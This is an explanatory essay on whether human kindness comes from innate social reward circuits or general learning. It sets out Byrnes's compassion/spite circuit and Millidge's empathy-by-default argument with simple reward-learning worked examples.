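# Innate social drives and learned values as sources of human kindness

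## What would it mean for kindness to be innate, and what would it mean for it to be learned?

Kindness, which psychologists often call prosociality, means caring about how other people fare and acting on that care. Researchers disagree about where it comes from. On one account, the human brain has inborn circuits that make other people's joy and suffering matter to us, much as inborn circuits make food and pain matter. On another, children start with no such circuits, or only crude ones, and use a general ability to learn to develop concern for other people over years of living among them. A third group rejects the choice between these accounts. The debate began in psychology and neuroscience, but some AI safety researchers have since joined it, because people who build learning machines must decide what to reward them for and would like to know whether kindness needs its own reward.

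### The parts of a kind act

A three-year-old at nursery sees her friend fall over and cry. Her own face crumples a little, and she walks over and hands him her stuffed rabbit. Several things may have happened, and each can occur without the others.

Noticing someone's distress takes perception and some grasp of other minds, but no goodwill. The psychopath of popular culture, for example, reads his victim perfectly and feels nothing. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Beren Millidge (2023) argues that any system that learns to predict its surroundings well enough will come to model the minds in them, because this improves its predictions.

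She may also have caught the feeling, a process psychologists call emotional contagion. In *Empathy is not in our genes*, Cecilia Heyes (2018) uses "empathy" only for cases where one person's emotion causes a similar emotion in another. Catching a feeling doesn't have to lead to helping. The girl's distress at the crying could as easily have made her leave the room.

She also cared, meaning she wanted him to feel better for his own sake. Psychologists call this empathic concern, or compassion. As Heyes points out, it doesn't require the two people to feel the same thing, since one can wish a frightened person well without being frightened.

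When a child brings a stuffed rabbit to a crying classmate, her help is partly a matter of skill, and nobody thinks that genes specify that particular way of comforting someone. She may also be following a norm, because the teacher tells the children to look after anyone who cries. While the teacher is watching, an observer can't distinguish a child who cares from one who comforts others only when the teacher is there to see it.

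"Is kindness innate?" is several questions, and their answers could differ. Caring is the part of kindness that matters most here and is the hardest to observe.

### Reward, prediction error and learned value

Most writers in this dispute borrow their terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how systems can learn from signals of success and failure. An essay in the magazine Asterisk divides modern AI into an architecture, a learning rule and a training signal, and the dispute is about the training signal.

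A reward function is the process that signals to a learner how well or badly things are going. A programmer writes the one in a chess program, and evolution supplied the one in an animal. In *Two subsystems* (2022, revised 2026), Steven Byrnes calls the components of an animal's reward function innate drives, which are genetically specified circuits that issue reward or punishment, as hunger and pain do. A social drive would be a circuit of this kind that responds to other people. Byrnes distinguishes drives from goals, such as wanting to get out of debt. No gene contains the concept of debt, so this goal grows out of drives together with everything a person has learned.

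The simplest learning rule fits on one line:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the learner's current estimate of how rewarding an action will be, and r is the reward the learner receives. The difference, r − V, is the prediction error. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far each error shifts the estimate.

Suppose the girl has never comforted anyone, so V for comforting starts at 0, and α is 0.5. She hands over the rabbit and finds something about the outcome rewarding, so r is 1. The prediction error is 1, and V rises to 0.5. The second time, the error is only 0.5 and V rises to 0.75. After the third, V is 0.875. Comforting now attracts her before any reward has arrived. If she has come to want it for its own sake because experience tied it to reward, it is a learned value. If comforting then brings no reward, r is 0 and V falls to about 0.44, and it keeps falling if the reward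 doesn't return. This kind of learner therefore unlearns false expectations, which will matter for some of the accounts below.

The rule is a simplification, and real learners also have to deal with delayed rewards. Neuroscientists still take the idea seriously as a description of brains because the responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel prediction errors, as the Asterisk essay notes.

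The rule cannot produce r. If r is 0 on every occasion, V stays at 0, no matter how clever the learner is or how many crying friends she meets. If she comforts her friend for the teacher's praise, something has to make praise rewarding, perhaps its past association with hugs, and something has to make hugs rewarding. Byrnes makes the same point with a stranger who insists that you ought to put pebbles in your ears. If you keep asking why, the stranger must eventually appeal to something you already find motivating, or the stranger has given you no reason to do it.

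A system can learn a great deal without any reward by predicting what it will see or hear next. But prediction alone gives it only a model of the world, and on most views a model does not by itself produce desires, so nearly everyone in the debate accepts that some reward function comes first. They disagree about how much of it is specifically social. In the example, r might be 1 because an inborn circuit responds to her friend's relief, because he hugged her, or because an unpleasant noise stopped.

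### Three positions

Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research, thinks that specific innate social drives exist. He divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and striatum and makes up more than 90 percent of the brain by volume, learns from scratch within a lifetime. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds inborn logic and sends the reward signals. Byrnes suggests that human and squirrel cortexes run roughly similar learning algorithms, and that humans learn to seek status while squirrels learn to bury nuts because their brainstems reward different things. He traces all motivation back to the Steering Subsystem, including the wish to behave ethically. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he proposes a particular circuit behind both compassion and the desire to feel liked. He considers the two-part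 brain "rock-solid" but calls the specific social drives speculative and "oversimplified at best". The Asterisk essay, which is sympathetic to him, calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

The second position gives the main role to general learning. It comes in at least three versions, which assume different things about reward.

Millidge goes furthest, arguing that even a "purely selfish" reward function can lead to concern for others, because a brain that has learned to predict its own rewards will tend to extend those predictions to other people in similar situations. He still gives evolution a role in strengthening this tendency, or in suppressing it toward rivals and outsiders, and he calls the whole argument "pretty speculative".

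Shard theory, which the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, treats a person's values as many separate influences on decisions, each active in the contexts that formed it. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, gives the example of someone whose reward center activates when a friend smiles. The brain reinforces the thoughts that led up to the smile, such as the decision to visit, and a "friendship-shard" forms. *The heritability of human values*, a critique of shard theory from behavior genetics, quotes Pope and Turner as saying that values grow from "crude, genetically hard-coded reward circuitry", so shard theory is not a blank-slate theory, though people sometimes take it for one. If the pleasure in a smile is itself inborn, the theory includes an innate social reward, and Pope and Turner disagree with Byrnes about how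 elaborate the inborn part is.

Heyes makes a narrower claim than either. She argues that emotional contagion comes from ordinary associative learning, the process by which a dog comes to link a bell with food. A crying baby hears crying while she feels distress, so the sound alone later brings on the feeling. A baby can't see her own face, so learning to link facial expressions with feelings depends on caregivers who imitate her expressions and on people who react to the same event together. The theory is about how feelings spread, and it does not explain why a child who has caught her friend's distress should want to help him. Heyes accepts clear evidence that genes contribute to differences in empathy between people, and she leaves open the possibility that they do so through social motivation. One could therefore accept her argument about contagion and still agree with Byrnes that caring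 rests on an inborn drive.

Developmental systems theorists, who work mostly in biology and its philosophy, hold the third position, that the inborn and the learned cannot be separated. Genes do nothing outside a body in an environment, and each stage of growth depends on the previous one. A child's brain develops with caregivers present from the start, so on this view there is never a purely genetic child to whom experience is later added. Heyes accepts much of this, writing that there are "no pure cases of nature or of nurture", but she thinks we can still answer the narrower question of whether genes or experience make one person's feeling match another's. Her reply seems reasonable, at least where someone can name the particular feature that needs explaining.

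### What each position predicts

Children who grow up without care seem to offer a test of whether kindness is learned. If it is, they should lack kindness to the extent that they lacked the relevant experience, and later experience should be able to supply it. Heyes draws this conclusion for empathy, which she says we cannot take for granted in each new generation. She cites evidence that children of depressed mothers, who mirror their children's expressions less, are less empathic. This fits her theory, but the genes these children share with their mothers could also explain it. Harm from deprivation wouldn't refute Byrnes, because on his account innate drives train a learning system that needs experience with people. He should expect the drive itself to survive, so that a neglected child still finds company rewarding even if she is bad at dealing with people. Developmental systems theorists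 would expect the effects to depend heavily on when the deprivation occurred, and wouldn't expect an inborn part of kindness to remain intact.

An inborn drive suggests that infants will show signs of concern early, before anyone could have taught them, while general learning suggests that concern will follow the experiences that build it. Neither prediction is very sharp, because an inborn drive can mature late, as the sex drive does, and learning can start very early. Newborns cry a good deal in their first hours, and Heyes thinks this is enough for them to link the sound of crying with the feeling of distress. She therefore looks at which cries affect a baby most. If the baby learned to cry at crying by hearing herself, these should be the cries most like her own, which an inborn sensitivity to others gives no reason to expect. A developmental systems theorist would add that hearing starts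 before birth, so even a newborn's response builds on earlier experience.

Brain injury and related conditions separate the first two positions better. If dedicated circuits carry the social rewards, some people could lack kindness while the rest of their minds work well. Byrnes thinks that high-functioning sociopaths come close, and says that they can correctly answer quiz questions about honor and justice without caring about either. Part of his evidence is that he has known a couple of them, which is weak support. He also mentions SM, a patient without an amygdala who has intact general intelligence but more or less lacks negative social emotions. Her case suggests that intelligence does not by itself produce the usual social feelings, but it does not show that those feelings are inborn, since Byrnes himself counts the amygdala among the parts of the brain that learn from scratch. Millidge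 expects that if ordinary reward learning produces concern for others, people without that concern will have wider trouble with reward, and he points to psychopaths' blunted emotions, risk-taking and poor learning from punishment. A substantial group of people who are cold but otherwise unimpaired would be evidence against his view. If the third position is right, the same injury should have different effects at different ages.

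Twin studies provide only indirect evidence on whether kindness is innate or learned. They compare identical with fraternal twins to estimate heritability, the share of the differences between people in one population that is associated with genetic differences. An inborn drive that everyone had to the same degree would have zero heritability, and a learned value could be highly heritable if genes affect how quickly people learn or what company they keep. If inborn social drives vary in strength, identical twins should resemble each other in kindness more than fraternal twins do. If upbringing explains most of the differences, children raised in the same home should resemble each other whatever their genes. An intermediate result would be compatible with almost any view, and developmental systems theorists doubt that such percentages reveal how any one child became kind. Heyes objects that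 the behavioral measures in these studies mix understanding emotion with sharing it, so a genetic effect could lie in either.

With machines, engineers can leave out a social reward and see what happens. Byrnes predicts that a brain-like AI without social drives would understand ethics but want to follow it only as a means to something else. He expects developers to build such systems by default, because they don't know how the human drives work and don't need them to make a capable machine. Millidge is more hopeful. He thinks a machine that learns to predict its own rewards might come to care about people to some degree if it represents their experiences much as it represents its own. Shard theory emphasizes which events training rewards and in what contexts. Heyes makes a more limited claim, about emotional contagion, and can point to a working example. Roboticists built a robot baby whose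 human caregiver imitated its facial expressions. After this training, it responded to smiles and frowns with matching expressions and internal states. This shows that contagion can be acquired through association, but not that babies acquire it that way, and nothing in the experiment gave the robot a reason to help anyone.

Today's language models are a less direct test than they might appear, because they learn from text that people wrote, much of it already about kindness. Byrnes's prediction is also about brain-like systems, and according to the Asterisk essay, he does not expect language models to become such systems. A developmental systems theorist would doubt that we can learn much about how children become kind from any machine without a body or a childhood.

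## How could inborn reward circuits make people kind?

Byrnes thinks that people have to learn to be kind, but that they learn it from an inborn signal. He uses hunger as a model. When an animal runs short of food, a small group of neurons in its hypothalamus makes it feel hungry and makes getting food rewarding. The same neurons also lower its fertility, slow its growth and dull its sensitivity to pain. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022, revised 2025), he expects similar small circuits to underlie social life.

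Genes can build a hunger circuit fairly directly, because a shortage of food changes the chemistry of the animal's own body. A friend's sadness affects the body of the person watching only once she understands that he is sad. Byrnes assigns that kind of understanding to the Learning Subsystem, which learns from scratch. In *Two subsystems*, he uses "learning from scratch" for any memory that starts empty and any learning algorithm that starts from random settings. But the reward has to come from the Steering Subsystem, which has no concept of a friend.

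### The grounding problem

Suppose an acquaintance, Rita, makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks you are stupid. It stings immediately. You understand the remark only because you have learned who Rita is, what the political argument is about and how people hint at things. Byrnes thinks the cortex stores such knowledge as a huge number of associations between unlabeled patterns of activity. Somehow one of these patterns has to set off the right inborn reaction.

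Genes can't specify the connection, because nothing in the genome could identify in advance which neurons will come to represent Rita. Appealing to learning doesn't help much, because learning needs a signal that marks right and wrong guesses, and a brain that could produce that signal would already have a way to detect insults. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem, and it applies equally to the thought "my friend is sad".

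Byrnes believes the problem has a solution, but he concedes that it may not, in which case he would be wrong that the cortex learns from scratch. A neuroscientist who thinks the cortex starts life with some social concepts has a much easier problem to solve, and less reason to accept the mechanism Byrnes proposes.

### From a face to a feeling

Byrnes builds his solution from four ingredients, which he set out in 2024 and revised in May 2026. He starts with crude inborn detectors. Parts of the brainstem run simple calculations on input from the eyes and ears, and some of these respond to things like a spider's skittering. They can react to a harmless centipede or miss a venomous spider that sits still. Byrnes argues in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* that nearly all animals also have detectors for their own species, since nearly all mate, fight, huddle or care for young without being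 taught. In humans, the triggers would include faces, voices and the way people walk. Any of these sets off what he now calls the social attention reflex.

With detectors alone, people would react only to what is in front of them, but most of us also get nervous when someone tells us there is a spider behind us. Byrnes explains this with short-term predictors, small learning circuits that he places mostly in the striatum and amygdala. Each one takes input from the cortex and learns to predict a particular inborn reaction, such as a racing heart. It updates its prediction V by a rule much like V ← V + α(r − V), except that r is the inborn reaction instead of reward. After some experience of spiders, the word "spider" is enough to activate the predictor, whose output can trigger the reaction by itself. In the same way, the thought of an absent friend can trigger the social attention reflex.

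The effect of this generalizing depends on where in the brain it happens. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes imagines a creature whose reward function punishes it only for seeing a spider. The creature soon learns to shut its eyes when it sees one, because that stops the punishment. If the predictors feed into the reward function itself, knowing that the spider is still there remains unpleasant, so the creature never learns this habit. Lasting concern for a friend who has left the room depends on the same arrangement.

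The third ingredient keeps the predictors from learning false associations. Someone who is daydreaming about a concert when a spider drops into view might come to associate her fear with concerts. Byrnes proposes that the brainstem prevents this by involuntarily shifting her attention to the spider. Her eyes turn and the daydream stops, so she is thinking about the spider when the predictor updates. The brainstem can also switch a predictor's learning on and off, which amounts to setting α to zero at certain times.

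One reader objected that attention isn't selective enough for this. If a spider lands on an old exercise bike in a dark basement, people don't become afraid of exercise bikes. In the discussion of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes more or less accepts that the predictor learns to treat the bike as a sign of danger, but he thinks the association is too weak for the person to notice and that a few uneventful encounters with other bikes erase it. That is possible, though it defends the theory by relying on an effect too small to feel.

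His fourth ingredient uses this control over attention and learning to detect what someone else seems to feel. The three-year-old whose friend falls over at nursery has learned from her own experience that crying goes with misery, and her cortex links the two concepts. One of her predictors has learned which cortical pattern accompanies actually being miserable. It learns only while she is attending to her own bodily feelings, when the pattern and the feeling reliably occur together.

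Now she sees her friend crying. The social attention reflex turns her toward him and, for a fraction of a second, cuts off her attention to her own body. During that time, her concept of misery doesn't have to match her own feelings, so it can respond to whatever else she is thinking about. The thought of him crying activates the concept, and the predictor fires. The predictor's output travels along a fixed line to the Steering Subsystem, where a gate lets it through only while the reflex is active. A signal that gets through therefore carries information about someone else's misery.

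In a sense the predictor has made an error, because the girl isn't miserable herself. An ordinary learner would correct the error, and the signal would fade after she had seen enough friends cry. Byrnes avoids this by having the predictor stop learning whenever attention to the body lapses. Millidge thinks concern for others can arise without a special mechanism like this, and the two disagree sharply on this point.

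Byrnes calls the brief readout a "transient empathetic simulation" and distinguishes it from empathy in the everyday sense. It is fast and involuntary, and it may involve no effort to see things from the other person's side. It also covers only feelings. The Steering Subsystem has inborn signals for pain and pleasure but no inborn response to saxophones, so it can't use the fact that a friend is looking at one. Byrnes thinks that when the readout is strong and lasts long enough, the observer's own feelings start to match it, which would be emotional contagion. The girl's crumpled face would be an example.

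In a simpler design, the brainstem could have inborn detectors for facial expressions that recognize a sad face without learned concepts. When a reader suggested this, Byrnes replied that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. That is evidence against a theory based on faces alone, but the reader had also suggested that voices convey feeling. Byrnes allows that when one rat helps another, the helper may just find a certain happy squeak rewarding. If an inborn response to squeaks could be enough for rats, an inborn response to crying could explain some human kindness. It would not explain why people care about a friend's sadness when they read about it in a letter, unless the predictors extended the response to such cases, which would make the design more like Byrnes's.

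### The compassion / spite circuit

A signal that somebody is unhappy isn't enough to motivate help, so Byrnes adds two more quantities and calls the result the compassion / spite circuit.

One part of Byrnes's proposed circuit is a setting that runs from friend to enemy. On the friend side, another person's pleasure is rewarding and their displeasure is punishing. These effects reverse on the enemy side, so the person's suffering becomes enjoyable. Byrnes suspects that two groups of neurons carry the setting and inhibit each other, as the neurons for hunger and fullness do. The setting may depend partly on whether good things happen when the person is around, so that someone who brings you food when you are hungry drifts toward "friend". He expects many other influences but doesn't try to list them.

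The other quantity is physiological arousal, the brief jolt of alertness you feel when you notice something important. In the circuit, arousal scales the reward up or down. You may feel equally warm toward your neighbor and your boss but react much more strongly to your boss's frown, because more depends on it.

Put together, these give a rough formula:

reward = friend setting × arousal × the other person's apparent pleasure

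The numbers below are invented, and only illustrate how the parts combine.

| Whom the girl notices | Friend setting | Arousal | Apparent pleasure | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend, crying | 1 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| An enemy, crying | −1 | 0.8 | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| An unimportant stranger, crying | 1 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| The friend, cheered up | 1 | 0.8 | +0.5 | +0.4 |

The first and last rows show how a child could learn kindness from the circuit's rewards. The girl's friend cries and she feels bad. She hands him her stuffed rabbit, he cheers up, and she receives a reward of 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value she places on comforting him rises from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.3 the next time, and it approaches 0.4 as long as comforting keeps working. Byrnes calls a learned value like this a desire, and on his account it lasts because the circuit produces a new reward each time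 her friend cheers up.

In the same way, a child who regards a classmate as an enemy can learn to enjoy making him cry. Byrnes's circuit can lead people to learn either kindness or cruelty, depending on a setting that he has mostly left unexplained.

The formula is also too simple. Byrnes thinks very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself, as when people feel overwhelmed, and that a shift from friend to enemy may change behavior in ways that a change of sign doesn't capture.

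### One circuit, four kinds of reward

In his November 2025 posts, Byrnes classifies the situations in which the circuit fires by whether you see the other person as a friend or an enemy and whether they are thinking about you at the time.

| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward | Approval Reward |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward | Provocation Reward |

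Sympathy Reward makes you want your friends to be happy, and Approval Reward makes you want them to think well of you. Schadenfreude Reward makes an enemy's misfortune pleasant. Provocation Reward makes it pleasant to upset an enemy who knows you are responsible, which leads people to pick fights. A single circuit produces all four rewards, and each name refers to a group of similar situations in which it does so.

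Byrnes proposes a way that a circuit that registers only another person's pleasure or displeasure could make people want to be liked, even though being liked means that the other person's pleasure is about you. Few things trigger the social attention reflex as reliably as someone turning to face you, making eye contact or calling out to you. At those moments the other person is nearly always thinking about you. The circuit is therefore most sensitive when the feelings it picks up are about you, so it rewards being liked without representing what those feelings are about.

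Byrnes attributes both compassion and the wish to be liked to one circuit, but his impression is that the two vary somewhat independently from person to person. He explains this by differences in what triggers the circuit. He imagines a woman named Phoebe who barely reacts to people across the room but reacts strongly when somebody looks her in the eye. Nearly all her social rewards arrive while someone is thinking about her, so she grows up caring more about admiration than about how others fare. He suggests the reverse pattern for many autistic people, who on his account respond readily to people in the background but find eye contact so intense that they avoid it. His explanation also leads him to predict that people with generally low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, will tend to want status more than they feel compassion, though he says he has not checked this and does not hold it strongly.

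### Sympathy Reward, and looking away

Sympathy Reward most obviously makes people want to relieve the suffering of those they like. Merely thinking about someone can trigger the reward, so this includes friends who are far away. Byrnes thinks Sympathy Reward also influences people's general principles, and that it is much of the reason the idea that no creature should suffer seems right to them.

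But people can escape a punishment that comes from noticing suffering either by helping or by no longer noticing. *Social drives 1* describes several ways to avoid noticing. A person can look away or think about something else. She can focus on a beggar's deformity instead of his face, so she hardly reacts to him as a person. She can come to see the sufferer as an enemy or as someone who doesn't matter, or persuade herself that he is doing fine. In the toy formula, each of these moves one of the numbers toward zero or changes its sign. Byrnes thinks people do all of them, and he counts dehumanization among the results.

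When a reader asked why the brain doesn't unlearn the knowledge that leads to the painful thought, Byrnes answered that beliefs come from prediction, not reward. Someone who knows that her friend Sally is unhappy can't decide to believe otherwise, although she can avoid the subject or look for reasons to doubt it.

Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone stays with a suffering friend. He explains this partly by anxiety, which pulls attention back to the problem, and partly by other drives, including love. He thinks Approval Reward also contributes, because people enjoy picturing themselves as compassionate and admired by others. Even on his account, then, Sympathy Reward alone does not reliably produce kindness, since a person with only that drive might learn to avoid looking at suffering.

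Sympathy can also go wrong when people do look. They waste it on teddy bears, or help the person in front of them even when that harms someone out of sight. A drive that responds to apparent pleasure even gives people some reason to slip a happiness drug into a sad friend's drink against his wishes. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward usually stops them, since the friend would be furious.

### Approval Reward

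Byrnes is more confident that people have an inborn drive to feel liked than he is about the circuit behind it, and he argued for the drive before he thought of the circuit. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he says that children crave admiration from an early age, even when it gets them nothing. He says he would be more pleased to hear that Tom Hanks admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do far more for his career. In his view, the wish to be liked seems to exist in every culture, but its strength varies a good deal between people, as sensitivity to pain does, whereas practically everyone picks up a learned trick like scratching an itch with their fingernails.

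These are everyday observations, and a defender of general learning could answer most of them. A child who has learned that admiration from important people tends to bring good things might well keep wanting it even when it brings nothing. Learned tastes also vary a lot between people. Byrnes needs to show that such a learned want would fade once it stopped bringing rewards, and the Tom Hanks example alone doesn't show that.

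The drive would have large effects if it exists. Helping people earns their gratitude, so Approval Reward makes people want to help, but for the same reason it makes them claim credit, dodge blame and flatter. It also makes them seek prestige. Byrnes now thinks its effect depends on how high the stakes feel, rather than on how much one admires the other person, as he used to think. He reports that his nine-year-old son worked tirelessly to impress his parents but didn't care at all about the worship of a four-year-old who visited regularly.

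Approval Reward also makes people follow norms. They adopt the standards of those whose approval matters to them, which is why thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds rather than forty-year-olds. People can learn almost any norm this way, so Approval Reward can make a person honest or ruthless, or lead them to read widely or practice skateboarding, depending on whose approval they want.

Byrnes uses pride to explain how wanting approval can lead people to behave well in private. Thoughts alone can trigger the circuit, so a person can feel faintly approved of just by imagining how she would look to someone she admires. He suspects that most people do this constantly, perhaps thousands of times a day, and mostly without noticing. Someone whose friends admire kindness can therefore enjoy being kind when nobody is there. A reader pointed out that people also feel guilty about things they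 are sure nobody will discover. Byrnes answered that consciously believing you are safe doesn't cancel the gut reaction, and elsewhere he compares it to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside.

It is debatable whether any of this is kindness. If the girl at nursery comforts her friend so that he will like her, she is not acting for his sake. Approval Reward could still contribute a great deal to real kindness by keeping her attention on people whose suffering she would otherwise avoid and by making her want to be someone who cares, but only if the people around her admire caring.

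Approval can explain why people obey a norm, but one reader doubted that it could explain why they began to enforce norms on others. Punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers take it as a sign that the punisher values honesty, and they would have no reason to do so unless they had already seen people punish what they dislike. The desire for approval therefore could not have motivated the first punishments. Sympathy for the victim might have motivated them in the case of lying, the reader added, but people also punish each other for wearing the wrong clothes, which has no obvious victim.

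Byrnes replied with a two-step explanation, the first step of which doesn't involve approval. Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Beth's lobbying threatens to spoil Alice's evening, so Alice's brain classifies Beth as more of an "enemy", and Alice gets angry and lashes out. Everyone grows up around such quarrels and learns that people get angry at those who do things they dislike. The second step relies on this knowledge. Carol admires Doris, who cares about honesty. If Carol gets angry at Ella for lying, Doris will conclude that Carol cares about honesty too. Carol expects this, so her anger feels good to her.

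The reader found the reply plausible, provided that Byrnes could say more about how someone becomes an enemy. That is a big condition, because Byrnes admits he hasn't worked out this mechanism in detail, and the first step is almost entirely this mechanism. The reply also requires giving up the idea that approval alone could produce norm enforcement, since the anger must come from some other source before approval can encourage and direct it.

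### How much of this has anyone observed?

Byrnes is less confident about the parts of his theory closest to kindness. He regards the inborn detectors and the short-term predictors as solid. He feels "pretty good" about the parts that involve attention and the readout of other people's feelings, and he calls the compassion / spite circuit speculative. As far as he knows, nobody has found the neurons for the friend-or-enemy setting or the social attention reflex in any animal, including humans. If he had to guess, he would place the reflex in the medial preoptic part of the hypothalamus, a region that UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals brain circuits behind why we help others* links to both parenting and comforting.

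Research on how animals turn against each other is related to the friend-or-enemy setting but doesn't test it. The Transmitter's *From friend to foe*, a news report, describes recordings from mice as another mouse became an aggressor. Threat-sensitive neurons in the amygdala began firing more strongly in response to the newly aggressive mouse, and more neurons of one type responded in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. Byrnes counts both regions as parts of the Learning Subsystem. The recordings fit his claim that predictors there learn who is dangerous, but they also fit many other theories. They don't show whether an inborn setting in the hypothalamus or brainstem causes the change.

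The theory is also hard to test by observing people's behavior. A reader of *Social drives 1* raised several awkward cases with Byrnes, including the compassion that a soldier may feel for a wounded enemy. Byrnes answered that the setting can flip from enemy to friend and back within a second or two, depending on what the person is paying attention to. The reader complained that he seemed to be adding parts to the model as he went, and proposed several experiments, including one on whether stage fright grows with the number of faces a speaker looks at. Byrnes doubted that such experiments would settle much, and openly acknowledged that he could explain either result. If nervous speakers looked at the audience more, he could say that eye contact causes stage fright, and if they looked less, he could say that they were avoiding it. Neither result would therefore support the theory. Byrnes also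 acknowledged how much of what he had told the reader was early brainstorming.

Published assessments of the circuit are hard to find. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* praises Byrnes's two-part picture of the brain rather than the circuit, and the latest version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* is a preprint, a format that doesn't require peer review. Byrnes puts more hope in anatomy than in psychology experiments. He suggests finding one of the inborn detectors, such as the one for faces, tracing its outputs, and studying each destination as a candidate for the social attention reflex.

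## Could general learning produce kindness without any social reward?

Byrnes's circuit needs a gate, an attention reflex and a predictor that stops learning at the right moments. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Millidge tries to explain how concern for others could arise from purely selfish rewards, without any of these parts.

### Caring by mistake

Millidge points out that the cortex builds a very detailed model of the world but receives reward as a few simple signals. No animal can try every situation to see how rewarding it is, and an animal that plans also needs estimates for situations it has only imagined. So the brain learns a reward model, which estimates the reward a situation will bring from the cortex's description of it and gives similar estimates for similar descriptions.

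Millidge expects the cortex to represent "I am in pain" and "he is in pain" in much the same way. Using one concept of pain for everyone is more efficient, because entirely separate concepts for oneself and others would take about twice the storage and twice the experience to learn. The reward model learns from the animal's own injuries that pain is bad, and then also gives a bad score to somebody else's pain. Millidge calls this "proto-empathy" and acknowledges that it starts as an error.

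He thinks the same kind of error happens in two systems. In the system that estimates reward for planning, the error makes the observing animal want the other's pain to stop. In a separate system, mainly in the amygdala, that learns to predict bodily reactions such as flinching, the error makes the observer wince. Caring and emotional contagion would then have similar origins in different circuits.

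If Millidge is right, concern for others should come in degrees, grow with similarity and appear in nearly all mammals. He cites surveys in which people empathize more with their own group and with species more closely related to humans. He also reports that rats become more sensitive to pain after watching another rat get shocks, and that they won't pull a lever for food if it shocks another rat. A reader of Byrnes's reply objected that territorial mammals show no such general concern. Most of this evidence fits both views, because Byrnes also expects people to favor those they count as friends and expects other social animals to have inborn social drives.

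### Tofu, feta and other people's hugs

Byrnes replied in October 2024 with *Against empathy-by-default*, which calls the argument "really obviously flawed". Tofu and feta look alike, and you can pick up both with a fork, but nobody likes feta because they like tofu. A child who loves tofu might feel warmly toward her first piece of feta until she took a bite. Byrnes thinks the same goes for "me eating tofu" and "my friend Ahmed eating tofu", since only the first relieves your own hunger. An adult never confuses the two, and a brain that can tell them apart can also learn to value them differently.

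A numerical example shows how the correction would work. Suppose the reward model of the girl from the nursery scores a hug by adding two weights. The first is a shared weight for all hugs. The second is a "self" weight if she gets the hug, or an "other" weight if somebody else does. All three weights start at 0, and a hug she receives brings a reward of 1. After each hug, the prediction error shifts the two weights in that sum by the same amount.

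At first she learns only from her own hugs. The "shared" and "self" weights rise together until they add up to 1, so each stops at 0.5, while the "other" weight stays at 0. Then she sees her friend get a hug, and her reward model adds the "shared" and "other" weights to predict a reward of 0.5 + 0 = 0.5. His hug has half the value of her own, though nothing has ever rewarded her for it, and this is what Millidge calls proto-empathy.

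But no reward arrives, so the prediction error is −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.25, the shared weight falls to 0.375 and the other weight to −0.125, which halves the value of her friend's hug to 0.25. The correction also makes her estimate of her own hugs too low, at 0.875. The next hug she gets partly corrects this by raising the shared and self weights. If her friend's hugs and her own alternate, the value of his falls to about 0.05 after five rounds, and the weights approach the values in the second row of the table.

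| What she has learned from | Shared | Self | Other | Value of her own hug | Value of her friend's hug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only her own hugs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both, when his hugs bring her nothing | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Both, when an innate drive pays 0.3 for his hugs | 0.43 | 0.57 | −0.13 | 1 | 0.3 |

The shared weight never disappears. Byrnes accepts something similar about real brains, since thinking about anyone's happiness presumably activates some of the same neurons as being happy. He even suspects that evolved social mechanisms use this overlap. But the motive does disappear, and he says it "doesn't even last five minutes, let alone a lifetime". In the last row, an inborn drive provides some reward for the friend's pleasure. This leaves a smaller error to correct, and the value stays at 0.3 for as long as the reward continues.

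The example also weakens Millidge's point about storage. Keeping two sets of concepts would take a lot of storage, but the girl needs only one concept of a hug and a marker for whose hug it is. Real brains would need slightly more. A single "other" weight for every kind of event wouldn't be enough, because it would have to lower the value of a friend's pleasures and raise the value of his pains. The learner would need a separate correction for each kind of event, or a way to switch off the estimate whenever the event is happening to someone else. Either seems to require much less storage than a second set of concepts.

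If the reward model had no information about whose hug it was, the error would never go away. Hugs would sometimes be rewarding and sometimes not, and she would value them all at the average. Byrnes considered this possibility and thought a brain would have difficulty implementing it. Such an animal would also undervalue its own food, to its detriment.

### What might stop the correction?

Byrnes had raised a version of this objection, with chocolate instead of tofu, in the discussion under Millidge's essay. Millidge partly agreed. He thinks people often do lose empathy with age and experience, and get used to seeing both suffering and joy.

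Byrnes also conceded that he still cringes when he sees somebody take a punch to the stomach, which he explains by the fact that some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose a flicker at the edge of your vision comes before a blow 2 percent of the time. It's worth tensing your stomach 50 times to be ready for one blow, so a sensible learning system would hardly adjust after a false alarm. Emotional contagion might therefore survive as an error that does too little harm to be corrected. Helping can do the helper more harm, as one of Millidge's readers pointed out about the rats. A rat loses little by flinching at another's pain, but if it gives up food to prevent that pain, it loses food every time it makes the mistake, and learning ought to remove the behavior. The reader concluded that evolution must have added a push toward empathy.

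Millidge's main answer is that the brain uses the signal before it fades. Another region might check whether the person is a friend or an enemy and then issue a real reward or punishment. He cites a study of Israeli and Palestinian adolescents that used magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields. He reports that both groups' brains first responded to the pain of people on either side, then suppressed the response to the other side and increased the response to their own. Millidge thinks the suppression must be learned, because evolution couldn't have encoded in advance who the enemy would be.

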